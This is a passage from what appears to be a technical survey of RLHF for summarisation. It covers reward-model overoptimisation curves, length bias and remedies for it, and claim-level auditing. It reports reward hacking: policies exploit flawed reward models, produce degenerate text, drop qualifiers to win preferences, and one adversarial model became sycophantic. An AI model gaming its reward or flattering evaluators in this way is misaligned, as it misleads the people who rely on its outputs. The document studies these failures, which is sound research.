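| 2,048 | 6.6 | 87% | −2.3 |

At $N = 64$ the defect hardly matters. At 512 it removes almost all the benefit of selection, and at 2,048 a randomly chosen summary would be far better than the highest-scoring one.

### The fitted curves

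Measuring a whole curve with human judges is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. Their tasks were general instructions, not summaries. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of these models. The gold model could score any number of the resulting answers at little cost.

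Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first formula is for best-of-N and the second is for PPO. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it.

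The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For PPO, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*$$

With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-N peaks at $d = 2$, which is a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 samples. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, PPO peaks at a KL divergence of about 20. Whatever the constants, best-of-N loses its entire gain at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and PPO at about 7.4 times.

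Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to $N$ = 1,000 and then found that it predicted the results up to $N$ = 60,000. The PPO formula can't be right near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

With PPO, the answers both improved and deteriorated at much larger KL divergences than with best-of-N. Some of PPO's changes don't affect the score, so equal KL divergences don't mean equal amounts of optimisation. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the trained reward model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, as Stiennon and colleagues had found with summaries.

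Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less because it started better, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers tried only two policy sizes.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its summaries can still get worse with more training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on Reddit TL;DR. Each method applies a different loss to the gap between the two log-ratios in each pair. DPO's loss keeps rewarding a wider gap, though less and less. IPO's penalises any departure from a fixed gap, and SLiC's stops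 rewarding the gap once it is wide enough. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven penalty weights each, and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with the references.

For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With a weak penalty, the 6.9B models were often at their best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. IPO's win rates fell less than those of the other two methods, with little or no decline at 6.9B. The 1B models moved furthest from the baseline, and their win rates began to fall almost immediately.

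In DPO, the policy also supplies the implicit reward, so a larger policy means a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models help, so the benefit of size in DPO does not necessarily contradict the finding that a larger policy peaks at the same point.

The DPO loss allows this failure because it depends only on the gap between the two summaries' log-ratios. If the preferred summary has a log-ratio of +6 and the other −10, the gap is 16. Log-ratios of −4 and −20 give the same gap and so the same loss, but the policy then writes the preferred summary only about one fifty-fifth as often as the baseline did. The lost probability has to go to other summaries, including ones that no labeller compared, and the loss doesn't measure how good those are. However, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that win rates first improved as the preferred summaries became less likely,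 and got worse only past a certain point.

The PPO formula also fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, which is essentially the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well as the PPO formula, so the data support a curve with a peak but aren't enough to choose between the two formulas. A penalty on length didn't remove the peak.

### Two failed runs in the open reproduction

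Huang and colleagues trained their PPO models from four random seeds at each model size, all with a KL penalty weight of 0.05. Two of the 1B runs ended at KL divergences of about 50 and 85. Both received a higher reward than the others even after the penalty, but GPT-3.5 chose their summaries over the references less than 20% of the time. The policy had started to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

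At a KL divergence of 85, the penalty averaged 4.25 points, but the gain in the reward model's score was larger. The penalty discourages moving away from the baseline, but a large enough error in the reward model will outweigh it.

The reward models' accuracy gave little warning of this. The 1B reward models agreed with human labels 63% of the time, compared with 69% for the 6.9B ones, whose policies did well. Agreement with GPT-3.5 was a much clearer signal, at about 40% for the 1B reward models and 77% for the largest. This also means that GPT-3.5's judgements were biased against the summaries the 1B reward models favoured, but a summary with no spaces is clearly faulty whichever judge is used.

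### How much more data helps

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured how peak quality depends on the number of comparisons, using general chat prompts. The study used a 70B reward model as the judge and trained smaller ones, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of the judge's comparisons. It then optimised against each smaller model with best-of-$N$, up to $N$ = 8,192, and recorded the highest quality reached.

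Their theory predicts that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use. The reason is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers. The most they can do is help find the best of those answers, and the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a bell curve grows only as $\sqrt{2\log n}$. If $K$ is much smaller than $\log M$, some of the information goes unused. If it is much larger, the extra optimisation has nothing reliable to follow.

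If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, collecting ten times as many comparisons as Stiennon and colleagues' 64,832 would raise the peak by only about 10%. The KL divergence that the data can support would grow by about 2.3 nats.

For the 0.6B reward models with noiseless labels, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels. However, Aouad and colleagues added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so some of the improvement may come from a greater variety of prompts. The smallest dataset covered only two. They leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

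### What the remedies fix

The KL penalty keeps most policies close enough to the baseline for their scores to be meaningful. But Gao and colleagues found that it did not improve the quality of answers at any given KL divergence, and only made the policy settle earlier, much as ending training early would have. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The right weight for the penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards, so a value that works for one reward model may be too weak for another, or even for another run with the same settings.

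New labels deal with the problem more directly, because people can mark down the strange summaries that the old reward model overrated. Between their earlier and final reward models, Stiennon and colleagues added about 17,600 comparisons, of which about 15,000 included a summary optimised against an earlier reward model. They published the PPO curve only for the earlier 1.3B model, so it is unclear how far the new labels moved the peak.

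Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their PPO formula. If training covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final score rises by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

In the invented PPO example above, using two stages instead of one would raise the score at the old peak from 1.8 to 3.0. This is probably too optimistic, because it assumes every stage starts with the same easy gains as the first. The researchers didn't test this assumption and expect it to fail when the stages become too short. Fresh labels also don't reduce the ordinary noise in each reward model.

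An ensemble scores each summary with several reward models and uses the average, or a more cautious figure such as the lowest score. This helps when the models make different mistakes. If their errors are equally large and any two have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging $k$ models reduces the variance of the error to a fraction

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

of what it was. With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce it to 60%, and no number of models can reduce it below 50%. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors. The two final reward models of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other on 79% of pairs from the 6.7B baseline. If every pair were equally hard and their errors were independent, their agreement with labellers implies a figure of about 67%. Some pairs are harder than others, which could account for much of the difference. Eisenstein and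 colleagues put their conclusion in the title of a 2023 paper: ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Early stopping on human checks is the only one of these remedies that involves looking for the peak directly. Researchers save copies of the policy during training, have people judge each one and keep the best. They need about 170 comparisons per copy for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in win rate from 65% to 50%, and about 1,500 for a drop from 65% to 60%. Training statistics are a poor substitute for human checks. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found little or no relationship between the accuracy of the implicit reward and the win rate. Early stopping also can't raise the peak, which depends on the reward model.

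Most of these experiments used a model in place of human labellers, so they don't capture the mistakes that labellers make. Gao and colleagues point out that their gold model is right by definition, whereas people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. A policy can learn to exploit those mistakes too. If the sources are too long for labellers to check, even the human win rate could keep rising while the summaries get worse.

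## Experiments that separate length from quality

A longer summary has room for more of the source, so people who prefer it may be choosing better coverage, padding or both. Training on their choices often makes a policy write longer summaries, which researchers call length inflation. A win rate alone doesn't show how much of that extra length helps the reader.

Some of the preference for longer summaries clearly reflects quality. When labellers edited summaries to improve them, they mostly added words. The averages that Stiennon and colleagues report imply that only about a quarter of the edits shortened a summary. The researchers also considered the right length an open part of the task, because it depends on how a reader weighs brevity against coverage.

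### Three safeguards in the original study

Stiennon and colleagues' first safeguard was to keep only reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. The upper limit is twice the lower, so the policies still had plenty of room to write more than the references, and they learned to do so because labellers preferred longer summaries.

The researchers also plotted quality against length, and the 6.7B policy trained on feedback did better than the supervised baseline at every length. This comparison needs no assumption about how length affects quality, but summaries of equal length may come from different kinds of posts. If the baseline writes 45-token summaries only for complicated posts, while the trained policy writes them for most posts, then the baseline is judged on harder posts at that length.

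The last safeguard was a logistic regression that predicts which summary a labeller will prefer from the identities of the two policies and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. It can be written as

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(a_A - a_B + \gamma \log\frac{L_A}{L_B}\right)$$

where $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the strengths of the two policies, $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of their summaries, and $\gamma$ is the effect of length. Fitting the model to the labellers' choices gives the strengths and $\gamma$. If the lengths are equal, the logarithm is 0, and the formula gives the length-controlled win rate.

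In an invented example, a policy beats the references 70% of the time with summaries that are 20% longer, and $\gamma$ is 1.3. A 70% win rate corresponds to $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ inside $\sigma$. Length contributes $1.3 \times \log 1.2 = 0.24$ of this, which leaves 0.61, so the win rate at equal length is $\sigma(0.61)$, or about 65%. If $\gamma$ were twice as large, it would be 59%.

In the real data, controlling for length lowered the feedback models' win rate against the references by about 5 points. After this adjustment, the 6.7B policy still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of the gap between that policy and the supervised baseline of the same size.

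### When length control removes real quality

The regression uses the same length coefficient for every policy, but the study's news results suggest that this is too simple. The researchers fitted a separate line to these results for each system, relating quality ratings (from 1 to 7) to length. For each extra 100 characters, ratings rose by 0.14 points for the references, 0.38 for the 6.7B supervised baseline and 0.87 for the 6.7B policy trained on feedback.

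The estimate of how much length explains depends heavily on which policy's line relating score to length is used. The feedback policy's news summaries averaged 175 characters and scored 5.25, while the baseline's averaged 127 characters and scored 4.41. Lengthening the baseline's summaries to 175 characters along the baseline's line would close 22% of the gap in scores. Shortening the feedback policy's summaries to 127 characters along its own line would close 50%. Both estimates are reasonable, since an extra phrase may raise the score more for a policy that uses it well.

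The lines are also unreliable far from the lengths a system produces. At 314 characters, the average length of the news references, the feedback policy's line predicts a score of 6.46, higher than any system in the study achieved. But 314 characters is more than four standard deviations above that policy's average length, so there is almost no data behind the prediction.

The regression's length coefficient, $\gamma$, doesn't distinguish length added by facts from length added by filler. Suppose one policy writes the same summaries as another but adds an important fact to each, which makes them 20% longer. If people prefer its summaries 70% of the time, all of that advantage comes from better content. The regression would still attribute part of it to length if longer summaries generally win more often. The adjusted figure is the right one for a reader with a strict word limit, but it understates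 the benefit to someone who doesn't mind the extra length.

The length adjustment can also be too small. Because the regression already allows for each policy's strength, it estimates $\gamma$ from differences in length between summaries by the same pair of policies. If a policy tends to ramble in its longest summaries, $\gamma$ will be too low, and the win rate will keep some of the advantage from length. Having each policy summarise the same posts at several set lengths would be a better test, because the researchers would then control the length.

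### The reward model's response to shorter edits

The labellers' edits give a direct test of length bias in a reward model, because one summary in each pair is an attempt to improve the other. The table shows what percentage of the time the reward models and a separate group of people preferred the edited version, according to the study's appendix.

| Edit | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model | People |
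|---|---|---|---|
| Made the summary shorter | 63.6 | 66.0 | 76.2 |
| Made the summary longer | 86.8 | 89.2 | 88.6 |
| All edits | 81.2 | 83.7 | 85.6 |

The main text of the paper gives slightly different figures for the shorter edits, 62.6% for the 6.7B reward model and 76.4% for people. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, but the reward model scores at least 10 percentage points lower than people in both versions.

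Most of this doesn't show in the overall average, because about three quarters of the edits made the summary longer. If the two kinds of edit had been equally common, the 6.7B reward model would have preferred the edited version 78% of the time and people 82%.

The people in the test also preferred the shorter edits less often than the longer ones. They may share some of the reward model's bias towards length, or it may be harder to notice that a cut has improved a summary than that an added fact has. Either way, the reward model favours length more than they do.

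Ordinary pairs of summaries show a similar but smaller difference. On pairs from the 6.7B supervised baseline, the larger reward model chose the longer summary 60% of the time and labellers chose it 57% of the time. On pairs from the trained policy, the figures were 60% and 56%. There was no difference on pairs from the 1.3B baseline. A gap of a few percentage points hardly affects how often the reward model agrees with labellers, but a policy in training can raise its reward on every post by writing slightly longer summaries.

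### Length bias in automatic metrics

Replacing the reward model with a traditional metric does not avoid length bias. In *Length Does Matter*, Guo and Vosoughi (2023) tested 14 metrics on summaries that three older models wrote of news, how-to articles and Reddit posts. They sorted the examples into 100 groups by source length and reference length to control for both. Within these groups, longer summaries scored higher on most metrics.

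The longer summaries might have scored higher because they were better, so Guo and Vosoughi then shuffled the summaries and scored each one against the reference for a different document. A shuffled summary is about the wrong subject, so quality can't explain why a longer one scores higher. The table shows the estimated change in score, on a scale of 0 to 100, when a summary moves up by a tenth of the length distribution.

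| Metric | News, matched | News, shuffled | How-to, matched | How-to, shuffled | Reddit, matched | Reddit, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 1.43 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 1.10 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.39 | 0.18 | 1.17 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore | 0.27 | −0.42 | 0.26 | −1.05 | −1.10 | −1.12 |

After the shuffle, about 60% of the length effect on ROUGE-1 remained for news and how-to articles, and nearly all of it remained for Reddit. A longer summary has more chances to match common words in any reference. Accidental matches of two-word sequences are less likely, which may be why the effect on ROUGE-2 almost disappeared for news. BERTScore gave longer shuffled summaries lower scores, perhaps because extra text dilutes the meaning it compares.

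These effects are large compared with the improvements that papers usually report. Moving a news summary up by a tenth of the length distribution adds 0.72 points of ROUGE-1, while Deutsch and colleagues found an average reported improvement of 0.5. The same increase in length adds 0.46 points even when the summary is of the wrong article.

Guo and Vosoughi propose a correction. A statistical model predicts the score at the summary's actual length, $\hat s_g$, and at the length of the reference, $\hat s_r$. The adjusted score is

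$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - \alpha\, s\,\frac{\hat s_g - \hat s_r}{\hat s_g}$$

where $s$ is the original score and $\alpha$ is the share of the length effect to remove. If the original score is 40, the predictions are 42 and 40, and $\alpha$ is 0.25, the adjusted score is 39.5.

Removing a quarter of the effect worked best on average, raising the rank correlation between the metrics and human judgements of 14 systems by 0.1. But the judges rated coherence, not how much each summary covered, so the test can't show whether the correction also removed credit for useful content.

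### How much a length-only reward achieves

If length inflation accounts for most of what RLHF achieves, a reward based on length alone should work nearly as well as a reward model. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Long Way to Go*, using a 7B model on web questions, technical questions and dialogue. They did not study summarisation, so their results show only what can happen when a reward model learns little besides length.

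"A Long Way to Go" sorted answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide and measured how much PPO raised the reward within each group. On web questions, these gains made up only 2% of the total increase in reward. The rest came from longer answers, as the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens. Gains within groups made up 53% of the increase for technical questions, where the starting model already wrote close to the length limit, and 27% for dialogue.

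In the main experiment, they replaced the reward model with the formula

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where $\text{len}(y)$ is the length of the answer and $L$ is a target length. With a target of 156 tokens, a 78-token answer scores 0.5 whatever its content. The table shows win rates against the supervised model in percent, according to a panel of simulated annotators built from OpenAI models.

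| Task | PPO with the reward model | PPO with the length-only reward | Longest of 8 supervised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 58 | 56 | 48 |
| Technical questions | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| Dialogue | 63 | 64 | 52 |

The reward models added almost nothing to what the length-only reward achieved. Training on that reward must also have changed something besides length that the simulated judges liked. On web questions and dialogue, choosing the longest of eight supervised answers produced longer text than this training did, but won much less often (last column). Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it learned to be more descriptive. Without the penalty, the win rates on these two tasks fell to 53% and 51%.

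They also found that much of the extra length was unnecessary. Rescaling the reward during training cut the average length of answers to web questions from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges preferred these answers to ordinary PPO's 49% of the time.

Balancing the preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones was less successful. The reward model's accuracy on web questions fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. This suggests that it had learned mostly about length, although balancing may also have removed useful data. On dialogue, the reward model's scores still had a 0.62 correlation with length after balancing.

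Length mattered much less on Reddit TL;DR, where it explained about a third of the gap between the feedback policy and the supervised baseline. That figure comes from human choices and the 2% from reward scores, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, the 48-token limit and the labellers' long training probably helped Stiennon and colleagues limit the effect of length.

### Penalising length during training

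The simplest remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each token. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) addresses length inflation in DPO, which has no separate reward to subtract from. A penalty of $\lambda$ per token can still enter DPO's loss. Subtracting $\lambda|y|$ from the reward in the original derivation, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in summary $y$, gives

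$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta h_w - \beta h_l + \lambda(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected summaries.

In the earlier DPO example, the gap inside $\sigma$ was 0.8 and the loss was 0.37. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.02 and the preferred summary is 10 tokens longer. The gap becomes 1.0 and the loss falls to 0.31, so training pushes the policy less strongly towards that summary. If the preferred summary is 10 tokens shorter, the gap is 0.6, the loss is 0.44 and the push is stronger. The data can't determine the right value of $\lambda$, which depends on how much better a summary has to be to justify another token. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found on Reddit TL;DR that a length penalty doesn't prevent other kinds of overoptimisation.

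A fixed price per token can also make bad, very short summaries profitable. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, observed this kind of collapse in reinforcement learning. At every penalty strength they tested, length dropped quickly and task performance got worse. They multiply the reward instead of subtracting from it:

$$\hat R = R \cdot \frac{1}{1+\kappa\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

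Here $R$ is the original reward, $\ell$ is the length of an output, $\bar\ell$ is the average length of several outputs for the same prompt, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the correction. If an output's original reward is zero, being short does not increase it.

Suppose the policy writes two summaries of a post. A good one has 40 tokens and a reward of 0.8, and a nearly useless one has 5 tokens and a reward of 0.15. Subtracting a penalty of 0.02 per token reduces the rewards to 0 and 0.05, so the short summary scores higher. A multiplicative penalty with $\kappa = 1/3$ reduces them to about 0.50 and 0.14, so the good summary still scores higher.

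Multiplication makes the shortcut less attractive but doesn't always remove it. In this example, the useless summary would score higher again if $\kappa$ were above about 7.3. Li and colleagues therefore calibrate the strength so that it doesn't discourage the best outputs. They report shorter answers with no loss of reward in preference training, but their results are for general tasks, where the right length may vary much more than it does for summaries.

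### Changing the reward signal

Other remedies try to prevent the reward from favouring length. *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model that generates text instead of a number. The model is trained to turn a rejected summary into the preferred one and to reproduce a preferred summary unchanged. Each token in the policy's summary earns +1 until the summary departs from the reward model's version. After that, a token earns 0 if it matches what the reward model would have generated and −1 if it doesn't.

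The policy therefore learns which parts of a summary to change, instead of receiving one score that might reflect the summary's length. Both positive and negative scores are necessary. In a test on safety dialogues that used only negative scores, the 7B policy learned to write nothing 86% of the time.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, keep the ordinary reward model and change its training data. They use a language model to rewrite answers, either changing the length but not the content, or making the content worse at about the same length. If the reward model prefers a long answer A to a shorter answer B, but prefers B in most versions of the pair where only length has changed, they treat the original preference as length bias. They then train the reward model to prefer B to a version of A with the same content and B's length. They also train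 it to prefer an original answer to a version of about the same length with worse content.

By this test, 47% of the pairs were biased, but the researchers had selected pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, so the general rate is probably lower. The corrected labels also depend on the original reward model's judgement at equal length, which may be poor. After the correction, accuracy on a general benchmark rose from 48.6% to only 50.6%. On pairs in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer, it rose from 25% to 49%, so the reward model had stopped favouring the longer answer but still did no better than guessing.

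This method may be harder to apply to summaries. An editor can often shorten a general answer by removing padding, but a 30-token summary may have none, so a shorter version would have to leave out information.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, try to detect exploitation without specifying length as the problem. They train one policy, the Hacker, to find texts that the reward model overrates. A classifier, the Auditor, learns to recognise such texts from the reward model's internal representations, while the Hacker tries to evade it. In the final training, the policy receives

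$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the text is genuinely good, and $\gamma$ now sets how strongly doubt reduces the reward. With a reward of 2, an estimate of 0.3 and $\gamma$ at 1, the policy receives 0.6.

Like Li and colleagues' formula, this multiplication makes sense only for positive rewards. Many summaries have negative scores when the references average 0. A summary with a score of −2 and an estimate of 0.1 would receive −0.2, so the Auditor's low estimate would raise its reward.

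The table gives the average lengths before and after each of the three remedies. Lengths are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Task | Supervised baseline | Ordinary PPO | PPO with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 7B model | Dialogue summaries | 147 | 164 | 145 |
| Kim and colleagues, 3B model | General instructions | 2,061 | 2,048 | 1,118 |
| Beigi and colleagues, 7B model | Texts scored against reference summaries | 148 | 346 | 168 |

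Zhou and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on summaries. Their remedy kept the length close to the baseline's, and GPT-4 preferred the results to the baseline's about 80% of the time, compared with 54% for ordinary PPO. The labels also came from GPT-4, though, so the win rate may partly reflect preferences shared by the labeller and the judge. On Reddit TL;DR, where people had provided the labels, GPT-4 preferred the remedy's summaries to ordinary PPO's 72% of the time. (The paper gives the increase under ordinary PPO for the 7B model as 27.31, but its own averages imply 17.41.)

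Kim and colleagues' result concerns a different problem. Ordinary PPO did not make the answers longer, because the supervised model already wrote long ones. Their remedy cut the answers almost in half, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 19% to 37%. Shorter answers alone don't explain this improvement, because another remedy, ODIN, which gives the reward model a separate output for length, produced even shorter answers but reached only 12%.

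The 148 tokens in the last row is about three times the limit that Stiennon and colleagues used, so the task is different from theirs. Beigi and colleagues compared several remedies. A KL penalty reduced the average length to 271 tokens, an ensemble of reward models to 221 and ODIN to 198. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's outputs reduced it to 191, so the Auditor made a further difference. Their method also had the highest ROUGE-L score and the best win rate against the supervised baseline, as judged by GPT-4o.

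### When another bias takes over

A length penalty can encourage another fault, such as dropping qualifiers, even when summaries become shorter and their win rate rises. Suppose a source reports that a drug may help some patients. One summary keeps the qualifiers, has 40 tokens and gets a reward of 1.0. Another says that the drug helps, has 34 tokens and gets 0.9. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, a policy that was equally likely to write either would learn to keep the qualifiers 88% of the time. A penalty of 0.03 per token changes the rewards to −0.20 and −0.12, and the policy would then keep the qualifiers only 17% of the time.

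Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a similar effect in general chat. They trained a 3B model against a recent Skywork reward model with no length penalty or one of two penalty strengths, running each setting four times. The penalties shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Neither confidence nor trivia accuracy changed without the penalty, so the penalty must have caused both changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same.

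The model may have become less accurate because it was exploiting confidence, but this is less certain, since shorter answers also leave less room to work out a fact before stating it. The increase in confidence is more worrying for summaries, because a summariser that must be brief can save words by dropping qualifiers.

Tests of a corrected reward model on existing texts can miss failed corrections. Many corrections estimate how strongly the reward depends on length in a fixed collection of texts and then subtract that dependence, so the length bias in that collection is zero by construction. But the policy then writes different texts, in which length, confidence and accuracy may be related differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction that works, one that replaces one bias with another and one that overcorrects can all produce the same results on a fixed collection, even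 if the researchers know the true quality of every text in it.

To tell whether a method has removed a length bias or shifted it to another feature, researchers have to examine what the policy writes after training and measure other features as well as length. Lamparth and colleagues classified 30 published works on reducing biases and found that none reported the evidence needed to show that a bias was gone rather than shifted.

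The remedies above only partly solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues judged the trained policy's summaries on criteria that included accuracy and conciseness, but a single overall verdict can hide a loss in one behind a gain in the other. Kim and colleagues report that their correction raised the reward model's benchmark score for factual accuracy from 36% to 46% but lowered its scores for following precise instructions and for mathematics. Beigi and colleagues' method depends least on knowing the bias in advance. They also found that a Hacker trained only to cheat on coding tests became more sycophantic, which is further evidence that one kind of exploitation can lead to another. In the length experiment, however, ROUGE-L would hardly change if a summary lost the word "may".

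Neither length control in evaluation nor the concise prompt that Rafailov and colleagues gave their judge carries this risk by itself, because both change the reported win rate without changing the policy. The risk returns if developers use the adjusted win rate to choose between policies, since a policy can then gain by being brief at the expense of accuracy. For summaries, a direct test would be to train two policies from the same baseline, one with the length remedy and one without, and have people check the summaries from both against the source for coverage, accuracy and missing qualifiers.

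## Checking summaries claim by claim

In a claim-level audit, the auditor splits the summary into single claims, decides whether the source supports each one, and then lists the key facts from the source that the summary omits. A single overall verdict doesn't show which claims are unsupported or which facts are missing.

### Claim precision and coverage

The audit produces two numbers:

$$\text{claim precision} = \frac{|C_{\text{sup}}|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|K_{\text{in}}|}{|K|}$$

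Here $C$ is the set of claims in the summary and $C_{\text{sup}}$ is the subset that the source supports. $K$ is the set of key facts in the source and $K_{\text{in}}$ is the subset that appears in the summary. If the source supports four of a summary's five claims, the summary's claim precision is 80%. If the summary contains three of the source's eight key facts, its coverage is 38%.

Either score is easy to raise on its own. Copying the source's first sentence gives perfect precision, and copying the whole source gives perfect coverage. The coverage score resembles the content-unit score of Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, but its facts come from the source, so a bad reference summary can't distort it. However, someone has to decide which facts are key. Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that how much a summary removes matters less than whether the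 reader can still recover the missing context.

Precision also depends on how the auditor splits the summary into claims. Suppose a drug helped women and a summary says that it helped men over 50. If the auditor treats this as one claim, it is wrong and precision is 0. Precision rises to 50% if the auditor splits it into "the drug helped patients" and "the patients were men over 50", because the first claim is correct. In *FABLES*, an audit of book summaries, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) therefore prompted the splitting model to keep each claim's time, place and cause where possible.

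Many summaries can contain errors even when precision is high. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, about 40% of ten-claim summaries will contain at least one error.

### Four kinds of error

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a Google study by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), introduced the distinction between intrinsic errors, which misrepresent information from the source, and extrinsic errors, which add information that the source doesn't contain. Neither category covers information that the summary leaves out.

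The table applies a fuller list to one invented source sentence: "In a trial of 84 adults, the drug eased symptoms in women over 50."

| Error | Example summary | Checking the claims | Listing missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The drug did not help women over 50. | Catches it | Shows that the true result is missing |
| Unsupported addition | In a trial of 84 adults, the drug eased symptoms in women over 50 without side effects. | Catches it | Finds nothing missing |
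| Omission | A trial tested a drug on 84 adults. | Finds no error | Shows that the result is missing |
| Overgeneralisation | The drug eases symptoms. | Catches it only if the auditor checks the claim's scope | Shows that the patient group and trial size are missing |

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines some of these errors formally. Let $D$ be the source, $E$ outside knowledge and $s$ a sentence in the summary. The sentence is contradicting if the source logically implies that it is false ($D \vDash \neg s$). It is fabricated if $D$ implies neither $s$ nor $\neg s$, and $D$ and $E$ together don't imply $s$.

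If $D$ alone doesn't imply the sentence but $D$ and $E$ together do, the label is "Out-Dependent". One article in their data mentions the golfer Jack Nicklaus's six green jackets, and a summary credits him with six Masters titles. Only a reader who knows that the Masters champion gets a green jacket can confirm this. Whether such additions are acceptable depends on the summary's purpose, as the SciNews results in the 2026 comparison by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues showed.

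Under these definitions, "The drug eases symptoms" counts as fabricated unless outside evidence shows that the drug works in general. An invented statement about side effects gets the same label, so a reader can't tell from the label alone that the first error came from dropping a qualifier.

### How a dropped qualifier gets past a labeller

Suppose a source reports a drug's benefit only for women over 50, and the summary says "The drug eases symptoms." This is unfaithful compression. The summary makes one claim, and a strict auditor rejects it because it omits the restriction, so precision is 0%. A lenient auditor accepts it because the source mentions eased symptoms, so precision is 100%.

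The source contains three key facts: the drug eased symptoms, the patients who benefited were women over 50, and the trial had 84 participants. The summary includes only the first, so its coverage is one third. Both omissions appear in the list of missing facts even if the auditor was lenient, but the list doesn't distinguish between them. Without the trial's size, readers can't tell how weak the evidence is, while omitting the patient group changes the claim itself, so a man of 30 might conclude that the drug would work for him. The auditor therefore also needs to check whether each omission would lead a reader to believe something the source doesn't support.

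A labeller comparing two fluent summaries may overlook the dropped qualifier. Every word in the short version has a close match in the source, so nothing looks invented, and the labeller has to spot an omission. Even a labeller who notices it may choose the short version for its clarity, since restoring "in women over 50" lengthens it from four words to eight. If both summaries drop the qualifier, the labeller's choice between them can't reflect the omission.

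People may also accept a summary as faithful when only most of it is. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether labels follow this rule on four benchmarks that give each summary a single label. They had five language models rate every sentence, then compared the labels with each summary's lowest sentence rating, which follows the rule, and with its average rating.

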